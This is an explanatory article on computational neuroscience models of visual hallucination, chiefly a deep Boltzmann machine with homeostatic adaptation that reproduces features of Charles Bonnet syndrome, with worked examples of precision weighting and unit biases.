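# Neural Network Models of Hallucination: Perception Generated Without Matching Input

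## Hallucination, illusion and imagery, and what a generative model is

A visual hallucination is an experience of seeing something that nothing in front of the eyes accounts for. People have them in eye disease, psychosis and some dementias, after taking psychedelic drugs, and after long periods with nothing to look at. Since the early 2010s, researchers have modelled several of these states with artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. Typically they train a network on images, then remove its input or change its settings, and look for image-like content that the input does not contain. Chatbots' false statements are also called hallucinations, but they are a separate subject.

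Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, define hallucinations as compelling perceptual experiences in the absence of external stimuli. A fairly common example is seeing a figure in an empty bedroom while on the edge of sleep. In an illusion, the person misperceives an object that is there. Nielsen, Bjerager and colleagues (2026), in *Charles Bonnet syndrome in patients referred for cataract surgery*, cite the example of a coat rack mistaken for a person, and they did not count such reports as hallucinations. Voluntary mental imagery is under the person's control. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, describe someone choosing a new hairstyle who looks in the mirror and imagines different cuts on the reflection. Reichert and colleagues note that such images also lack the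 vividness of perception and seem to be in the mind's eye rather than out in the world.

These definitions apply only partly to a network. A researcher can check whether a network's internal state matches its input, but not whether anyone experiences that state as compelling. For a model, hallucination therefore means a percept-like state with no matching external stimulus.

### Three conditions in people

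People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost vision and have visual hallucinations that no psychiatric illness explains. The Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described the syndrome in 1760 in his grandfather Charles Lullin, an 89-year-old magistrate who, after cataract surgery, saw men, women, birds and buildings that he knew were not real (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026, *Beyond Hyperexcitability*).

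Estimates of how common Charles Bonnet syndrome is depend heavily on the clinic and the definition. *Prevalence of Charles Bonnet syndrome in low vision* (Subhi, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) pooled eleven studies of 4,521 visually impaired people and estimated a prevalence of 19.7% (95% confidence interval 13.8% to 26.4%). Applied to the 239 million people worldwide with at least moderate visual impairment, that rate gives about 47 million cases. This worldwide figure is rough because six of the eleven studies did not state how they defined the syndrome, and most of the patients came from specialist clinics. Nielsen and colleagues, who used strict criteria and saw patients with better eyesight, diagnosed it in only 11 of 391 people awaiting cataract surgery (2.8%). Some authors count only complex hallucinations, of recognisable things such as people, animals or objects, while others include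 simple ones such as flashes, dots and shapes. Reichert and colleagues estimated that about 50% of visually impaired patients have simple hallucinations and about 15% have complex ones.

The content is varied and often odd. *Epidemiology and phenomenology of the Charles Bonnet syndrome in low-vision patients* (Christoph, Boden and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 13 patients. Eight saw animals or animal-like creatures (six mentioned cats), four saw people or parts of bodies, and four saw patterns or colours. For eleven of them the images lasted only seconds. One of the cataract patients saw a detailed blue wire-mesh fence covering walls and people; another saw still images of relatives, living and dead. Only four of the 13 patients found the images clearer than their normal sight, and six found them less clear, although clinical descriptions often stress that the images are sharp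 despite the patient's poor eyesight.

Patients usually understand that what they see is not there, and clinicians use this insight to tell the syndrome from psychosis. But six of the 13 patients did not recognise the images as unreal at first, and Altieri and Battaglini cite studies in which up to 60% were initially confused, especially when the image suited its surroundings. Studies that require full insight for diagnosis, as the cataract study did, cannot show how often insight is missing. The early confusion suggests that an image need not have any feature that marks it as unreal.

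According to *Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects*, drugs such as LSD, psilocybin (the compound in magic mushrooms) and DMT can produce intensified colour, distortion, illusion, mental imagery and both elementary and complex hallucinations, depending on the dose. Geometric patterns are especially common, appearing in 32.6% of the roughly 3,800 accounts of inhaled DMT in *Phenomenology and content of the inhaled N, N-dimethyltryptamine (N, N-DMT) experience*. The imagery can come with eyes open or closed. *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks* (Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman, 2024) contrasts psychedelic hallucinations with those of Charles Bonnet syndrome. Complex hallucinations in the syndrome mostly look like ordinary objects and arise spontaneously, whereas psychedelic ones tend to look less real and often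 develop from something already in the scene, much as people see faces in clouds. By the definitions above, much of what people see on psychedelics with their eyes open is therefore illusion.

Healthy people also hallucinate when researchers remove structure from their visual input. In *The Multifaceted Ganzfeld at the Crossroad Between Visual Perception and Consciousness*, Pistolas, Quétard and colleagues (2025) describe how people in a Ganzfeld, a uniform field of light, report seeing things that range from simple to complex. *Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld differ in frequency* classes this as perceptual deprivation, because light still reaches the eye, and keeps the term sensory deprivation for cases where stimulation stops, as under a blindfold. *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder* summarises an experiment in which 13 sighted volunteers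 wore opaque blindfolds for five days. Ten hallucinated, most starting within the first 24 hours, and they saw things ranging from spots of light to faces and landscapes.

### Classifiers and generative models

A classifier is a network that maps an image to a label. Peters and colleagues use a toy world to show how a generative model differs. Every picture in this world shows one bear, either a real one, which is big, or a teddy, which is small, at some distance from the camera. Write *o* for the picture (the observation) and *z* for the hidden facts behind it: kind of bear, size and distance. A classifier learns p(z | o), the probability of the hidden facts given the picture, and nothing else. A generative model represents the joint probability p(o, z) of pictures and facts together. It usually does so in two parts:

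p(o, z) = p(o | z) × p(z)

The prior p(z) is how often each kind of bear occurs at each size and distance, and the likelihood p(o | z) is how such a bear would look.

To recognise a bear, a generative model infers the facts z from the picture o using Bayes' rule, which states that p(z | o) is proportional to p(o | z) × p(z). The same two distributions can be used to generate pictures. Drawing a set of facts from p(z), then a picture from p(o | z), produces a new picture of a bear without any input. A pure classifier cannot do this on its own, although outside procedures can produce pictures from one. Peters and colleagues caution that a generative model may hold all the necessary probabilities and still need an additional mechanism for sampling from them.

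Whether a network is generative is a separate question from which way signals travel through it. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) describes a simple network of three areas in a row. If each area passes its output only to the next one up, the network is feedforward, and signals travel bottom-up, from the input towards the higher layers, in a fixed number of steps. Lateral connections return an area's output to the same area for the next step, and feedback connections carry it top-down to a lower area. A network with either kind of connection is recurrent.

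The distinction between recurrent and feedforward networks is not sharp. Any recurrent network that runs for a limited number of steps can be "unrolled" into a feedforward one that computes the same thing, with a copy of each area for every step. The unrolled version may need far more units and connections than a brain could hold. The distinction matters for recurrent processing theory, which ties visual experience to signals sent from higher visual areas back to lower ones.

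The two distinctions are separate, since a classifier can be recurrent and a feedforward network can approximate inference in a generative model. People often confuse them because the usual ways of inverting a generative model pass signals back and forth between layers. So the fact that a network produces content its input lacks does not show that feedback produced it.

### Perception as analysis by synthesis

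The reason to expect a generative model in the brain comes from an old idea about ordinary seeing. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz held that people see whatever objects would have to be present to produce the current impression on the nervous system. The modern version is called analysis by synthesis. As Reichert and colleagues describe it, the visual system first uses ambiguous signals from the eye to form hypotheses about what is in the scene, working bottom-up from simple features towards objects and faces. A generative process then turns a hypothesis into a top-down prediction of what the image should contain, and the visual system tests the prediction against the image. If perception works like this, the brain is always using a mechanism that can produce detailed scenes, and hallucination doesn't require a separate one.

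Some vision scientists do not accept that ordinary recognition needs the synthesis step. People can classify a photograph in 150 to 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signals to travel around a feedback loop. Defenders of the generative view reply that the experiments used clear, high-contrast pictures, for which the sensory evidence would outweigh any prediction, so the speed is consistent with both accounts.

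Recordings from monkeys give the idea qualified support. In *The Brain's Second Look*, Shi (2026) recorded from two face-selective areas of the macaque brain, one higher in the visual hierarchy than the other, while the animals looked at degraded pictures of faces. Activity in the lower area led, as in feedforward processing, whereas the higher area might have been expected to lead if top-down signals were filling in the missing detail. But after the monkeys learned which intact face matched each ambiguous black-and-white one, activity in the lower area distinguished the ambiguous faces better than before. These results suggest that a poor image alone does not trigger top-down inference, and that the animal may also need prior knowledge that can resolve the ambiguity.

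### Weighing expectation against evidence

Predictive processing, a family of theories close to analysis by synthesis, adds an account of how much each side counts. Suzuki and colleagues describe the percept as a "best guess" about the causes of sensory input, in which the influence of predictions and of sensory signals depends on their estimated precision, or informally their reliability. In statistics, precision is one divided by the variance. When the uncertainty on both sides follows a bell curve, the best combined estimate is an average weighted by precision:

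estimate = (precision of expectation × expectation + precision of evidence × evidence) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

Suppose someone walking a familiar road in light fog expects the next lamppost to be 20 metres ahead, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The precision of this expectation is 1 ÷ 2² = 0.25. Their visual estimate is 30 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, which is a precision of 1. The combined estimate is (0.25 × 20 + 1 × 30) ÷ 1.25 = 28 metres, close to the visual estimate. Now suppose the fog thickens and everything else stays the same.

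| Standard deviation of the evidence | Precision of the evidence | Weight of the evidence | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | 80% | 28 m |
| 2 m | 0.25 | 50% | 25 m |
| 4 m | 0.0625 | 20% | 22 m |
| 20 m | 0.0025 | 1% | 20.1 m |
| no usable evidence | 0 | 0% | 20 m |

In the last row the evidence drops out of the formula, leaving 0.25 × 20 ÷ 0.25 = 20, so the estimate equals the expectation rather than falling to zero. Vin, Galbraith and colleagues (2026) explain Charles Bonnet syndrome in a similar way in *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders*. In their account, the visual system relies more on prior beliefs to fill the gap as signals from the eye degrade.

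The arithmetic leaves a good deal out. A distance is one number, but people's visual expectations cover countless possible scenes, and the average of those scenes would be a blur. To produce a cat, the system has to settle on one possibility. The formula doesn't account for timing either. Its weights change at once, but when sight fails gradually, hallucinations can take more than a year to appear. This suggests that a slower process is also involved, such as homeostatic adaptation, in which neurons adjust their own excitability to restore their usual activity. The formula also doesn't explain why most people with poor sight never hallucinate.

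Closed eyes are also hard to explain. All 13 of Christoph and colleagues' patients hallucinated only with their eyes open, although closing the eyes removes nearly all the evidence. Vin and colleagues report one explanation, that closing the eyes makes the brain certain that the signal is zero. In the formula, that would be precise evidence of darkness rather than an absence of evidence. This explanation fits the patients well enough, but by itself it would not predict that blindfolded volunteers hallucinate within a day.

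Researchers have used the theory to support nearly opposite explanations of psychedelic imagery. According to Suzuki and colleagues, some researchers attribute the imagery to a loosening of high-level expectations, which gives bottom-up signals more influence. In *Neural mechanisms of psychedelic visual imagery*, Stoliker, Preller and colleagues (2024) scanned 24 healthy adults with their eyes closed after psilocybin or a placebo, and inferred that higher visual areas inhibited early ones less under the drug. They interpreted this as a stronger top-down influence. Because the theory can accommodate either result, it explains little until someone specifies which expectations change and at what level. Altieri and Battaglini acknowledge that direct tests in Charles Bonnet patients are also scarce.

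Building a network removes some of that vagueness, because the modeller has to decide what the expectation consists of, where the network stores it, and whether and how it reaches the lower layers. But image-like content can appear for quite different reasons. A generative network may keep producing what it has learned once the input no longer corrects it, while an outside algorithm may draw patterns from a classifier that generates nothing in its own operation. What, then, can we learn about a network from content that matches nothing in its input?

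## A deep Boltzmann machine that hallucinates when its input is removed

Reichert, Seriès and Storkey modeled Charles Bonnet syndrome by training a network to generate simple images, then blanking its input and letting each unit slowly adjust its own excitability. After a silent period, the network began to produce the kinds of image it had learned. They first described the model in 2010, in *Hallucinations in Charles Bonnet Syndrome Induced by Homeostasis*, and published a longer study with a second set of images in 2013. Altieri and Battaglini describe the model as the first concrete computational model of the syndrome.

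### Random units and the energy of a state

The network is a deep Boltzmann machine. *Boltzmann machine* (Hinton, 2007) describes the basic type as a network of neuron-like units that switch on and off at random and have symmetric connections. In a symmetric connection, unit *i* affects unit *j* as strongly as *j* affects *i*.

Let x_i be 1 when unit *i* is on and 0 when it is off, and let w_ij be the weight of the connection between units *i* and *j*. Each unit also has a bias b_i, a constant input that sets how easily it switches on. The total input to unit *i* is its bias plus the weights of its connections to all the units that are on:

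z_i = b_i + Σ_j w_ij x_j

The unit then switches on with a probability that depends only on this total:

P(x_i = 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z_i))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. A total input of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an input of 3 gives 0.953, and an input of −3 gives 0.047.

Every on-off pattern of the whole network, or state, has an energy, which counts each connected pair of units once:

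E(x) = −Σ_(i<j) w_ij x_i x_j − Σ_i b_i x_i

Energy is low when the active units excite one another and high when they inhibit one another. If the units go on updating for long enough, the network visits each state with a probability given by the Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics:

P(x) = exp(−E(x)) ÷ Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The logistic curve follows from this formula because switching unit *i* on lowers the energy by z_i, which makes the "on" state exp(z_i) times as probable as the "off" state. Each update uses only one unit's own input, so there is no need to calculate Z, which would be infeasible for a network with thousands of units.

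The Hopfield network, an older relative of the Boltzmann machine, only makes changes that reduce its energy. In the slides for his 2024 Nobel Prize lecture, Geoffrey Hinton explains that such a network cannot escape from a poor local minimum, a state with lower energy than its neighbours but higher energy than others further off. The random switching in a Boltzmann machine occasionally raises its energy, which lets it leave such a state. A model of hallucination built this way can therefore move from one image to another instead of staying on the first it reaches.

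### Stacking the layers and training them

Some of the units are visible and represent the pixels of an image. The rest are hidden, and training determines what they respond to. Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2009), in *Deep Boltzmann Machines*, arranged the hidden units in layers above the visible one, with connections between neighbouring layers and none within a layer. A unit in a middle layer therefore adds up input from the layers below and above it. The model uses this top-down feedback at every step of interpreting an image, whereas an earlier design, the deep belief network, interprets images without it.

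Training lowers the energy of states that contain the training images. For a visible unit *i* and a hidden unit *j*, the change in weight is

Δw_ij = rate × (how often both are on given training images − how often both are on when the network runs freely)

A connection grows stronger if its two units are on together more often when the network responds to images than when it runs freely, and weaker if they are on together less often. Its weight stops changing once the two rates match.

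Free-running activity in a deep network takes a very long time to settle, so Salakhutdinov and Hinton start by training one pair of layers at a time. They use contrastive divergence, which replaces the long free run with a short one. It sets the hidden units from a training image, reconstructs the image from those units, and uses the reconstruction in place of free-running activity. Once the first hidden layer has learned to reconstruct images, its activity becomes the training data for the second hidden layer, and so on upwards.

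Joining the trained pairs of layers without adjustment would count the evidence twice, because the signals that the second hidden layer sends down to the first come from the same image. Salakhutdinov and Hinton correct for this by doubling the input from the image while they train the bottom pair. In the assembled network, the input from the image is no longer doubled, and signals from the second hidden layer make up the rest.

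### Shapes, digits and units that are usually off

All versions of the hallucination model had three hidden layers. In 2010 Reichert and colleagues used images of 20 × 20 pixels, each containing one triangle or square, and gave each hidden layer 26 × 26 units. Each unit in the first hidden layer was connected to a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, each unit in the second to a patch of 13 × 13 units in the first, and each unit in the third to the whole second layer, so only the third layer could respond to the image as a whole.

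The 2013 study used two training sets of 60,000 black-and-white images each. One contained squares and triangles of two orientations, in two sizes and various positions. The other was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shapes made analysis easy because any output could be compared directly with a few templates. But the training set included every possible shape image, so a network could do well by memorising them. Handwritten digits vary far more, and a network that generates a convincing 7 has usually not copied a particular training image. *A Hierarchical Generative Model of Recurrent Object-Based Attention in the Visual Cortex* (2011), by the same researchers, describes the digit network, which was larger, with hidden layers of 28 × 28, 28 × 28 and 43 × 43 units.

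Reichert and colleagues trained each layer with 30 passes through the images and left out the joint training that Salakhutdinov and Hinton add at the end. They also started the biases at negative values (−4 in the attention study). When they had started the biases at zero in that study, units tended to switch off when a shape appeared in their patch. With negative starting biases, most units stay off most of the time and switch on when something is present.

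In the 2010 network, damage to the input raised the activity of some units and lowered that of others. *Homeostasis causes hallucinations in a hierarchical generative model of the visual cortex*, a short report from 2011, explains that sparse activity was introduced so that losing input would generally mean losing activity, as deafferentation theories of the syndrome assume. Apart from the direction of the activity changes, the main results of 2013 did not depend on sparsity.

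### How a unit restores its usual activity

In real neurons, homeostatic adaptation takes hours to days. The model reduces the several biological processes behind it to one rule. After training, the researchers measured each unit's average activity in response to the training images and took this as its target p_i. They then changed the input, measured the new average a_i, and moved the unit's bias:

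Δb_i = η × (p_i − a_i)

The constant η (eta) sets the speed. It was 0.1 for the shapes and 0.04 for the digits in 2013, and the exact value did not affect the overall results. Each iteration averaged over 100 trials of 50 cycles, where a cycle updates every hidden layer at least once on the way up and back down. The biases stayed fixed within a trial and the weights throughout.

*The Neural Mechanisms of Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, a review posted as a preprint in 2026, describes the adaptation as an increase in gain. Strictly, a change in gain multiplies a unit's input, whereas this rule adds a constant to it. The difference matters when the input is blank, because multiplying zero still gives zero.

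Take a unit with a bias of −3 and a target of 0.2. With no input it switches on with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e³) = 0.047, well below target. To find the bias that restores the target, solve

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b)) = 0.2

which gives exp(−b) = 4, and so b = −ln 4 = −1.39. The bias has to rise by 1.61. With η = 0.1, the first step is 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.047) = 0.015, and after about 85 steps the bias reaches −2 and the probability 0.12. Progress then slows as the gap closes.

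A unit on its own that has adapted in this way just flickers at random a fifth of the time, which is not an image of anything. The result is different when units excite one another. Imagine two units in one layer and two in the next, with a weight of 2 on each of the four connections between them and the same bias on all four units. With so few units, the Boltzmann distribution is easy to work out exactly:

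| Bias | A unit on its own is on | Each unit in the group is on | All four are on together |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| −2.58 | 7.0% | 20% | 5.9% |
| −2 | 12% | 50% | 27% |
| −1.39 | 20% | 81% | 61% |

The group reaches the target of 20% after its biases rise by only 0.42, about a quarter of the rise the isolated unit needs. Its units also tend to turn on together. All four are on 5.9% of the time, about 37 times the 0.16% (0.2⁴) expected of four independent units that were each on 20% of the time. The group responds sharply to further small changes in bias. In the last two rows, a rise that takes the isolated unit from 12% to 20% takes the group from being fully on about a quarter of the time to well over half.

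If the four units represent the strokes of a 7, the extra activity comes largely as a 7.

### Turning hidden activity into an image

Since the input stays fixed during a trial, any hallucination has to be in the hidden layers. To inspect one, the researchers used a copy of the trained network as a decoder. They copied the state of one hidden layer into it, then calculated the activity of each lower layer from the layer above, down to the pixels. They used probabilities instead of random switching, which gives smoother grey images, and doubled the weights to make up for the missing input from below. The copy kept its original biases, so the adaptation under study could not affect the decoding. The decoder did not feed back into the running network.

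They then gave each decoded image a score of up to 1. For shapes, the score was the image's best match with any of the templates, with 1 for a perfect match. For digits, it was the confidence of a classifier built from an unadapted copy of the network.

Two observations suggest that the decoder did not draw digits from almost any hidden state, as a network trained to draw digits might. Before adaptation, it produced blank images from the hidden states that blank input evoked. After adaptation, it still produced some poor images, including indistinct digits and mixtures of two digits, so it did not turn every hidden state into a clean digit. A stricter test would be to shuffle the activity of the top layer, keep the number of active units the same, and check that the digits disappear. The classifier's score is also a weaker measure than template matching. Reichert and colleagues report that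 the score sometimes differed from human judgement on poor images.

### Adaptation repairs damaged recognition

The first experiment shows a benefit of the rule, which was not designed to produce hallucinations. The researchers turned 65% of the pixels black in images from both sets and presented the damaged images to the network. For digits, they used images that were not in the training data. Activity in all three hidden layers fell sharply, as did a classifier's accuracy in identifying the digit or shape from the decoded top layer.

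Then they switched on the adaptation. Activity rose back to normal, and accuracy recovered to nearly what it had been with undamaged images, where the error rate was close to zero for shapes and 7% for digits. In the 2010 study, the match between the decoded shape and the original averaged 0.98 with intact images, dropped to 0.46 when each pixel had a 65% chance of being off, and rose to about 0.9 after adaptation.

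The network's weights did not change, so it learned nothing new about the damaged images. Suppose a unit with a bias of −4 detects a stroke through ten pixels, each with a weight of 0.6. The complete stroke gives the unit a total input of 6 − 4 = 2, and it switches on with probability 0.88. Blackening 65% of the pixels leaves an average of 3.5 lit, so the total drops to 2.1 − 4 = −1.9 and the probability to 0.13. If the bias rises to −2, the unit responds to the damaged stroke with probability 0.52. Signals from neighbouring layers can make up the remaining difference, because other parts of the same digit also indicate that the stroke is present.

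The new bias also raises the probability that the unit switches on when there is no stroke at all, from 0.018 to 0.12. The more a unit compensates for faint evidence, the less evidence it needs, until it needs almost none. If the model is right about Nielsen and colleagues' cataract patients, most of whom did not hallucinate, most would have compensated enough to help them detect faint input but not enough to cause hallucinations.

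### Silence, then sudden images

In the second experiment, Reichert and colleagues held every visible unit at zero and let the hidden units adapt. Activity fell in all three layers, and the decoded images were blank. As the biases rose, activity recovered a little, but the images stayed blank for many iterations.

Then hallucinations appeared abruptly and soon reached high quality. The network produced digits of various classes, or shapes of various kinds, and moved among them over successive trials. Activity also began to recover faster at this point. The researchers conclude that the images themselves helped to restore the activity, since a mere by-product of rising excitability would not be expected to speed up the recovery. The small group in the table behaves similarly. Once its units begin to switch on together, they support one another's activity, so a small further rise in bias has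 a large effect.

The images varied in quality. In 2010, the average match to the best template was 0.83 after 40 cycles and 0.88 after 200, so some of the poorer images were passing states on the way to a stable one. Towards the end of a trial, the network tended to settle on one kind of object, though it never stopped fluctuating. The object was slightly less well formed in the lower layers than in the top layer.

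With the visible units at zero, the first hidden layer receives no input from below, so each unit's activity depends only on its own bias and on signals from the second hidden layer. Units within a layer are not connected to one another, so if the first layer as a whole represents a 7, the coordination must have come from above. Top-down signals therefore carry the content of the hallucinations in this model, and "feedback-driven" describes them accurately. But feedback did not trigger them, because the top-down connections stayed equally strong throughout the silent period and only the biases changed.

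### Why learned objects return and not noise

A bias responds only to its unit's own average activity. The rule doesn't refer to digits or to other units, so why doesn't every unit just flicker at its preferred rate, like the isolated unit in the example?

Suppose another group of four units represents a different object. Connections within each group still have a weight of 2, but connections between the groups have a weight of −2. When all four units of one group are on and the other group is off, the network represents a complete object, and the connections contribute −8 to the energy. When each group instead has one unit on in each layer, the network represents a jumble of parts. Two of the connections between the active units excite and two inhibit, so their contributions cancel to 0. The complete object is therefore e⁸, or about 2,980, times as probable as the jumble.

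Raising all the biases by the same amount doesn't change this ratio, because it lowers the energy of both states equally. It makes activity more probable relative to silence, but the weights still determine which units are active together.

In the full network the biases rise by different amounts, but a more general result covers that case. For a fixed set of weights, only one set of biases produces a given set of average activities. Among all the probability distributions with those averages, the one the adapted network arrives at is the closest to its original distribution for blank input, as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Independent flickering at the right rates would satisfy the homeostatic targets too. But the network could only produce it with different weights. (This holds exactly only if each trial is long enough for the averages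 to settle, and 50 cycles from a silent start may not be.)

The individual targets also explain why the hallucinations vary. About a tenth of the training digits are 7s, so a unit that is on only for 7s has a target of about 0.1. If the network hallucinated only 3s, that unit would stay below its target and its bias would keep rising until a 7 eventually appeared. Meanwhile, units that respond to 3s would exceed their targets and become less excitable. To bring every unit back to its usual average, the network has to produce a mixture of digits roughly like the one it learned from.

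The match is only approximate. In the 2010 study, squares were the least common hallucination in several adapted networks, although the original networks had generated images of squares at least as often as triangles. Restoring each unit's average activity does not restore all the relations among units, some of which originally came from the image.

Another test supports the view that the content of the hallucinations is in the weights. When the researchers let the weights keep learning from blank or noisy input, the network learned to generate that input and stopped hallucinating. Homeostatic adaptation, by contrast, preserves what the network learned before its input changed.

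Altieri and Battaglini object to explanations based purely on loss of input because patients' hallucinations are often highly structured and meaningful, which is hard to square with random spontaneous firing. Firing in the Boltzmann machine is also random, but it passes through connections that have learned about objects, so it mostly produces objects, and a small general increase in excitability is enough to trigger it. This answers the objection only if the brain's connections hold a comparable generative model. The simulation shows that such a model would be sufficient, but it cannot show that the brain has one.

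### A blank image as a stand-in for blindness

Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that seeing black is different from not seeing. They ask readers to treat the visible layer as representing activity at an early stage of vision, such as the primary visual cortex, so that a visible unit at zero represents a silent neuron rather than a dark point in the scene.

The model represents blindness by holding the visible units at zero, which in a generative model counts as firm evidence for an empty image. If the units were left free to vary, as they would be for missing evidence, a trained network would generate images without any adaptation. Salakhutdinov and Hinton ran two deep Boltzmann machines freely for 100,000 steps and obtained images resembling the training digits. If blindness were more like this free input, the model would predict hallucinations as soon as sight was lost. Its silent period,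 which the model's developers compare with the delay that some patients report, depends on treating blindness as evidence for an empty image that the rising biases must overcome.

The model therefore conflicts with the simple account of weighing expectation against evidence. In the lamppost example, expectation determined what was perceived because the evidence had become imprecise. Here the evidence for an empty image is as precise as ever, but the model hallucinates anyway because its units have become so excitable.

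It is also doubtful whether the early visual cortex goes silent in patients. According to Altieri and Battaglini, the deprived cortex stays active and its spontaneous firing increases. The model's hallucinations do not depend on an entirely blank image, however. They also emerged when the input was random noise and when the first hidden layer was held at zero instead of the image.

The images are also simplified. They are tiny and black and white, and each shows one object with no background, colour or movement. A handwritten 7 is a complex hallucination only in the sense that no single local feature could supply its learned structure. Still, the hidden layers contain more than the category "7". The decoder recovers a digit with a particular slant and shape, whereas a single unit that signals "dog" cannot distinguish a dalmatian from a poodle. Reichert and colleagues argue that this kind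 of detail is necessary for a visual experience, though not sufficient.

The model's connections are symmetric, with one weight serving both directions. This simplifies the mathematics but is not realistic, since the brain's feedforward and feedback connections are separate and anatomically different. When the researchers strengthened one direction relative to the other to imitate the effect of the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, the network was strictly no longer a Boltzmann machine, and the energy function no longer described it.

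*The Neural Mechanisms of Charles Bonnet Syndrome* proposes replacing the Boltzmann machine with modern networks that can learn from natural colour images. One candidate is the variational autoencoder, in which one part compresses an image into a short code and another turns codes back into images. Such a network could produce much more lifelike hallucinations. But the compressing part of a standard variational autoencoder works in a single bottom-up pass, so the network would lack the feedback that carries the content of hallucinations in the Boltzmann machine.

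## Testing the Boltzmann machine model against Charles Bonnet patients

Eye disease often spares part of the visual field, and patients hallucinate only some of the time. To see whether the network could reproduce such details, Reichert and colleagues damaged particular parts of it and compared the results with clinical reports. They knew most of those reports before they ran the simulations, so the matches show that the model can explain the findings, but they support it less strongly than correct predictions made in advance would.

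### Blanking half of the image

One experiment blacked out the top half of every training image, let the homeostatic rule adjust the biases, and then tested the network on entirely blank images. The stable hallucinations all lay in the top half. Networks that had adapted to completely blank input hallucinated shapes all over the image.

This happens because the rule adjusts each unit's bias to keep its average activity near a target. A unit that responds to the lower half still receives its usual share of shapes, so its average activity stays near the target and its bias barely changes. Units that respond to the upper half lose activity, so the rule makes them more excitable.

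Altieri and Battaglini write that patients' hallucinations appear in the area of lost vision, although Reichert and colleagues call the reports conflicting. Eye movements offer a further clue, because an image tied to a blind patch of the visual field should move with the eyes, while one tied to a place in the room should stay put. Hahamy, Wilf and colleagues (2020), in *How do the blind ‘see’?*, recorded this for five patients, and the hallucinations moved with gaze in four of them. But these patients were blind or nearly blind, so they had little intact visual field for comparison.

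The size of the blanked region also affected what the network hallucinated. In the 2010 version, Reichert and colleagues blanked a strip nine pixels wide on the right, too narrow for a triangle but wide enough for a square. Nearly all the stable hallucinations were squares, although squares were the rarest shape after the other kinds of blanking. In the 2013 version, which had large and small shapes, the large ones predominated when the whole image was blank, possibly because they evoke more activity and so do more to restore it. When only the top half was blank, small shapes were much more common. The few large ones were all downward-pointing triangles, the only large shape that could mostly fit into the blank half.

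In Reichert and colleagues' model, a whole figure has to fit inside the blind area, which they relate to the miniature, or "Lilliputian", figures that some patients see. An older explanation is that the figures appear against a real background that is too close for their size. If the model is right, patients with smaller blind areas should tend to see smaller figures. Testing this would require mapping each patient's blind area and comparing it with the apparent size of the figures, so single cases cannot settle the question. *Functional MRI study in a case of Charles Bonnet syndrome* (2019), for example, describes a man who saw moving red and blue miniature cartoons a month after he lost the sight in his better eye to optic-nerve disease.

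### Removing and silencing layers

Networks trained without the third hidden layer never learned to generate shapes, so they could not hallucinate them. Reichert and colleagues compare this with evidence from brain damage. Damage to early visual areas can cause complex hallucinations, but damage that extends to the visual association cortex, higher areas involved in recognising objects, appears to prevent them. The comparison is loose, because patients had learned what objects look like before the damage. Removing the third hidden layer from a trained network would be a closer comparison.

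When the researchers held the first hidden layer at zero from the start and let the other layers adapt, the upper layers developed hallucinations. But when they let the whole network adapt until it was hallucinating, and only then held the first hidden layer at zero, the hallucinations stopped.

A unit in the second hidden layer shows how both results are possible. Suppose it has an adapted bias of −1.5 and, during a hallucination, receives 2 from the first hidden layer and 1 from the third. Its total input is 1.5, so it is on with probability 0.82. Silencing the first layer reduces the total to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. The third layer then receives less and sends less back, so activity drops further. If the first layer had been silent throughout the adaptation, the bias would have risen to make up for the missing input. With a bias of 0.5, the unit is on with probability 0.82 again,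 with input from the third layer alone.

Reichert and colleagues designed the second experiment to match a case that Merabet and colleagues published in 2003. The patient had lost part of his sight through damage to early visual areas and saw coloured lights, human figures and faces. Merabet's team targeted the back of his head with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to affect the cortex through the skull. Ten minutes of stimulation at one pulse per second, a rate meant to suppress activity, stopped the hallucinations for about a week. Sham stimulation had no such effect.

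The case is a problem for the "release" theory that complex hallucinations occur because silent early areas no longer inhibit higher ones. Suppressing the early areas further should then have made the hallucinations worse. In the model, the early layer has become part of a loop that sustains the images. Higher layers supply the content, but the images also depend on signals coming back up from the early layer, so feedback alone does not sustain them.

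Merabet and colleagues also disrupted the hallucinations with pulses that produced flashes of light. Reichert and colleagues suggest that any strong interference with the early pattern might be enough, though they tested only silencing.

Together, the two simulations imply that lasting suppression would eventually fail, because the remaining layers would adapt and the hallucinations would return. The patient's relapse after a week is consistent with this, but the effect of the pulses may just have worn off.

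### Acetylcholine and drowsiness

Patients are more likely to hallucinate when they are drowsy. Reichert and colleagues link this to acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that, according to experimental evidence, emphasises sensory input over signals the brain generates itself. They extended this idea to every stage of the visual hierarchy by adding a balance factor λ, between 0 and 1, to the first and second hidden layers. The total input to unit *i* becomes

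z_i = b_i + 2λ Σ_below w_ij x_j + 2(1 − λ) Σ_above w_ij x_j

where the first sum covers the units in the layer below and the second those in the layer above. A value of 0.5 gives the ordinary network, and a value of 1 removes feedback altogether. In 2010 they let the biases adapt at 0.5 and tested the network at intervals with three values:

| λ | Acetylcholine | Signals from below | Signals from above | Hallucinations |
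|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | low | × 0.6 | × 1.4 | early and well formed |
| 0.5 | normal | × 1 | × 1 | later |
| 0.7 | high | × 1.4 | × 0.6 | none |

When the biases had shifted by an average of 0.5, the ordinary network was still silent, but the network with low acetylcholine was already producing better images than the ordinary network ever did. A patient at this stage would hallucinate only when drowsy. Low acetylcholine has such a large effect because it makes the feedback to the first hidden layer 40% stronger. It also weakens the signals from below, but that layer receives nothing from a blank image anyway.

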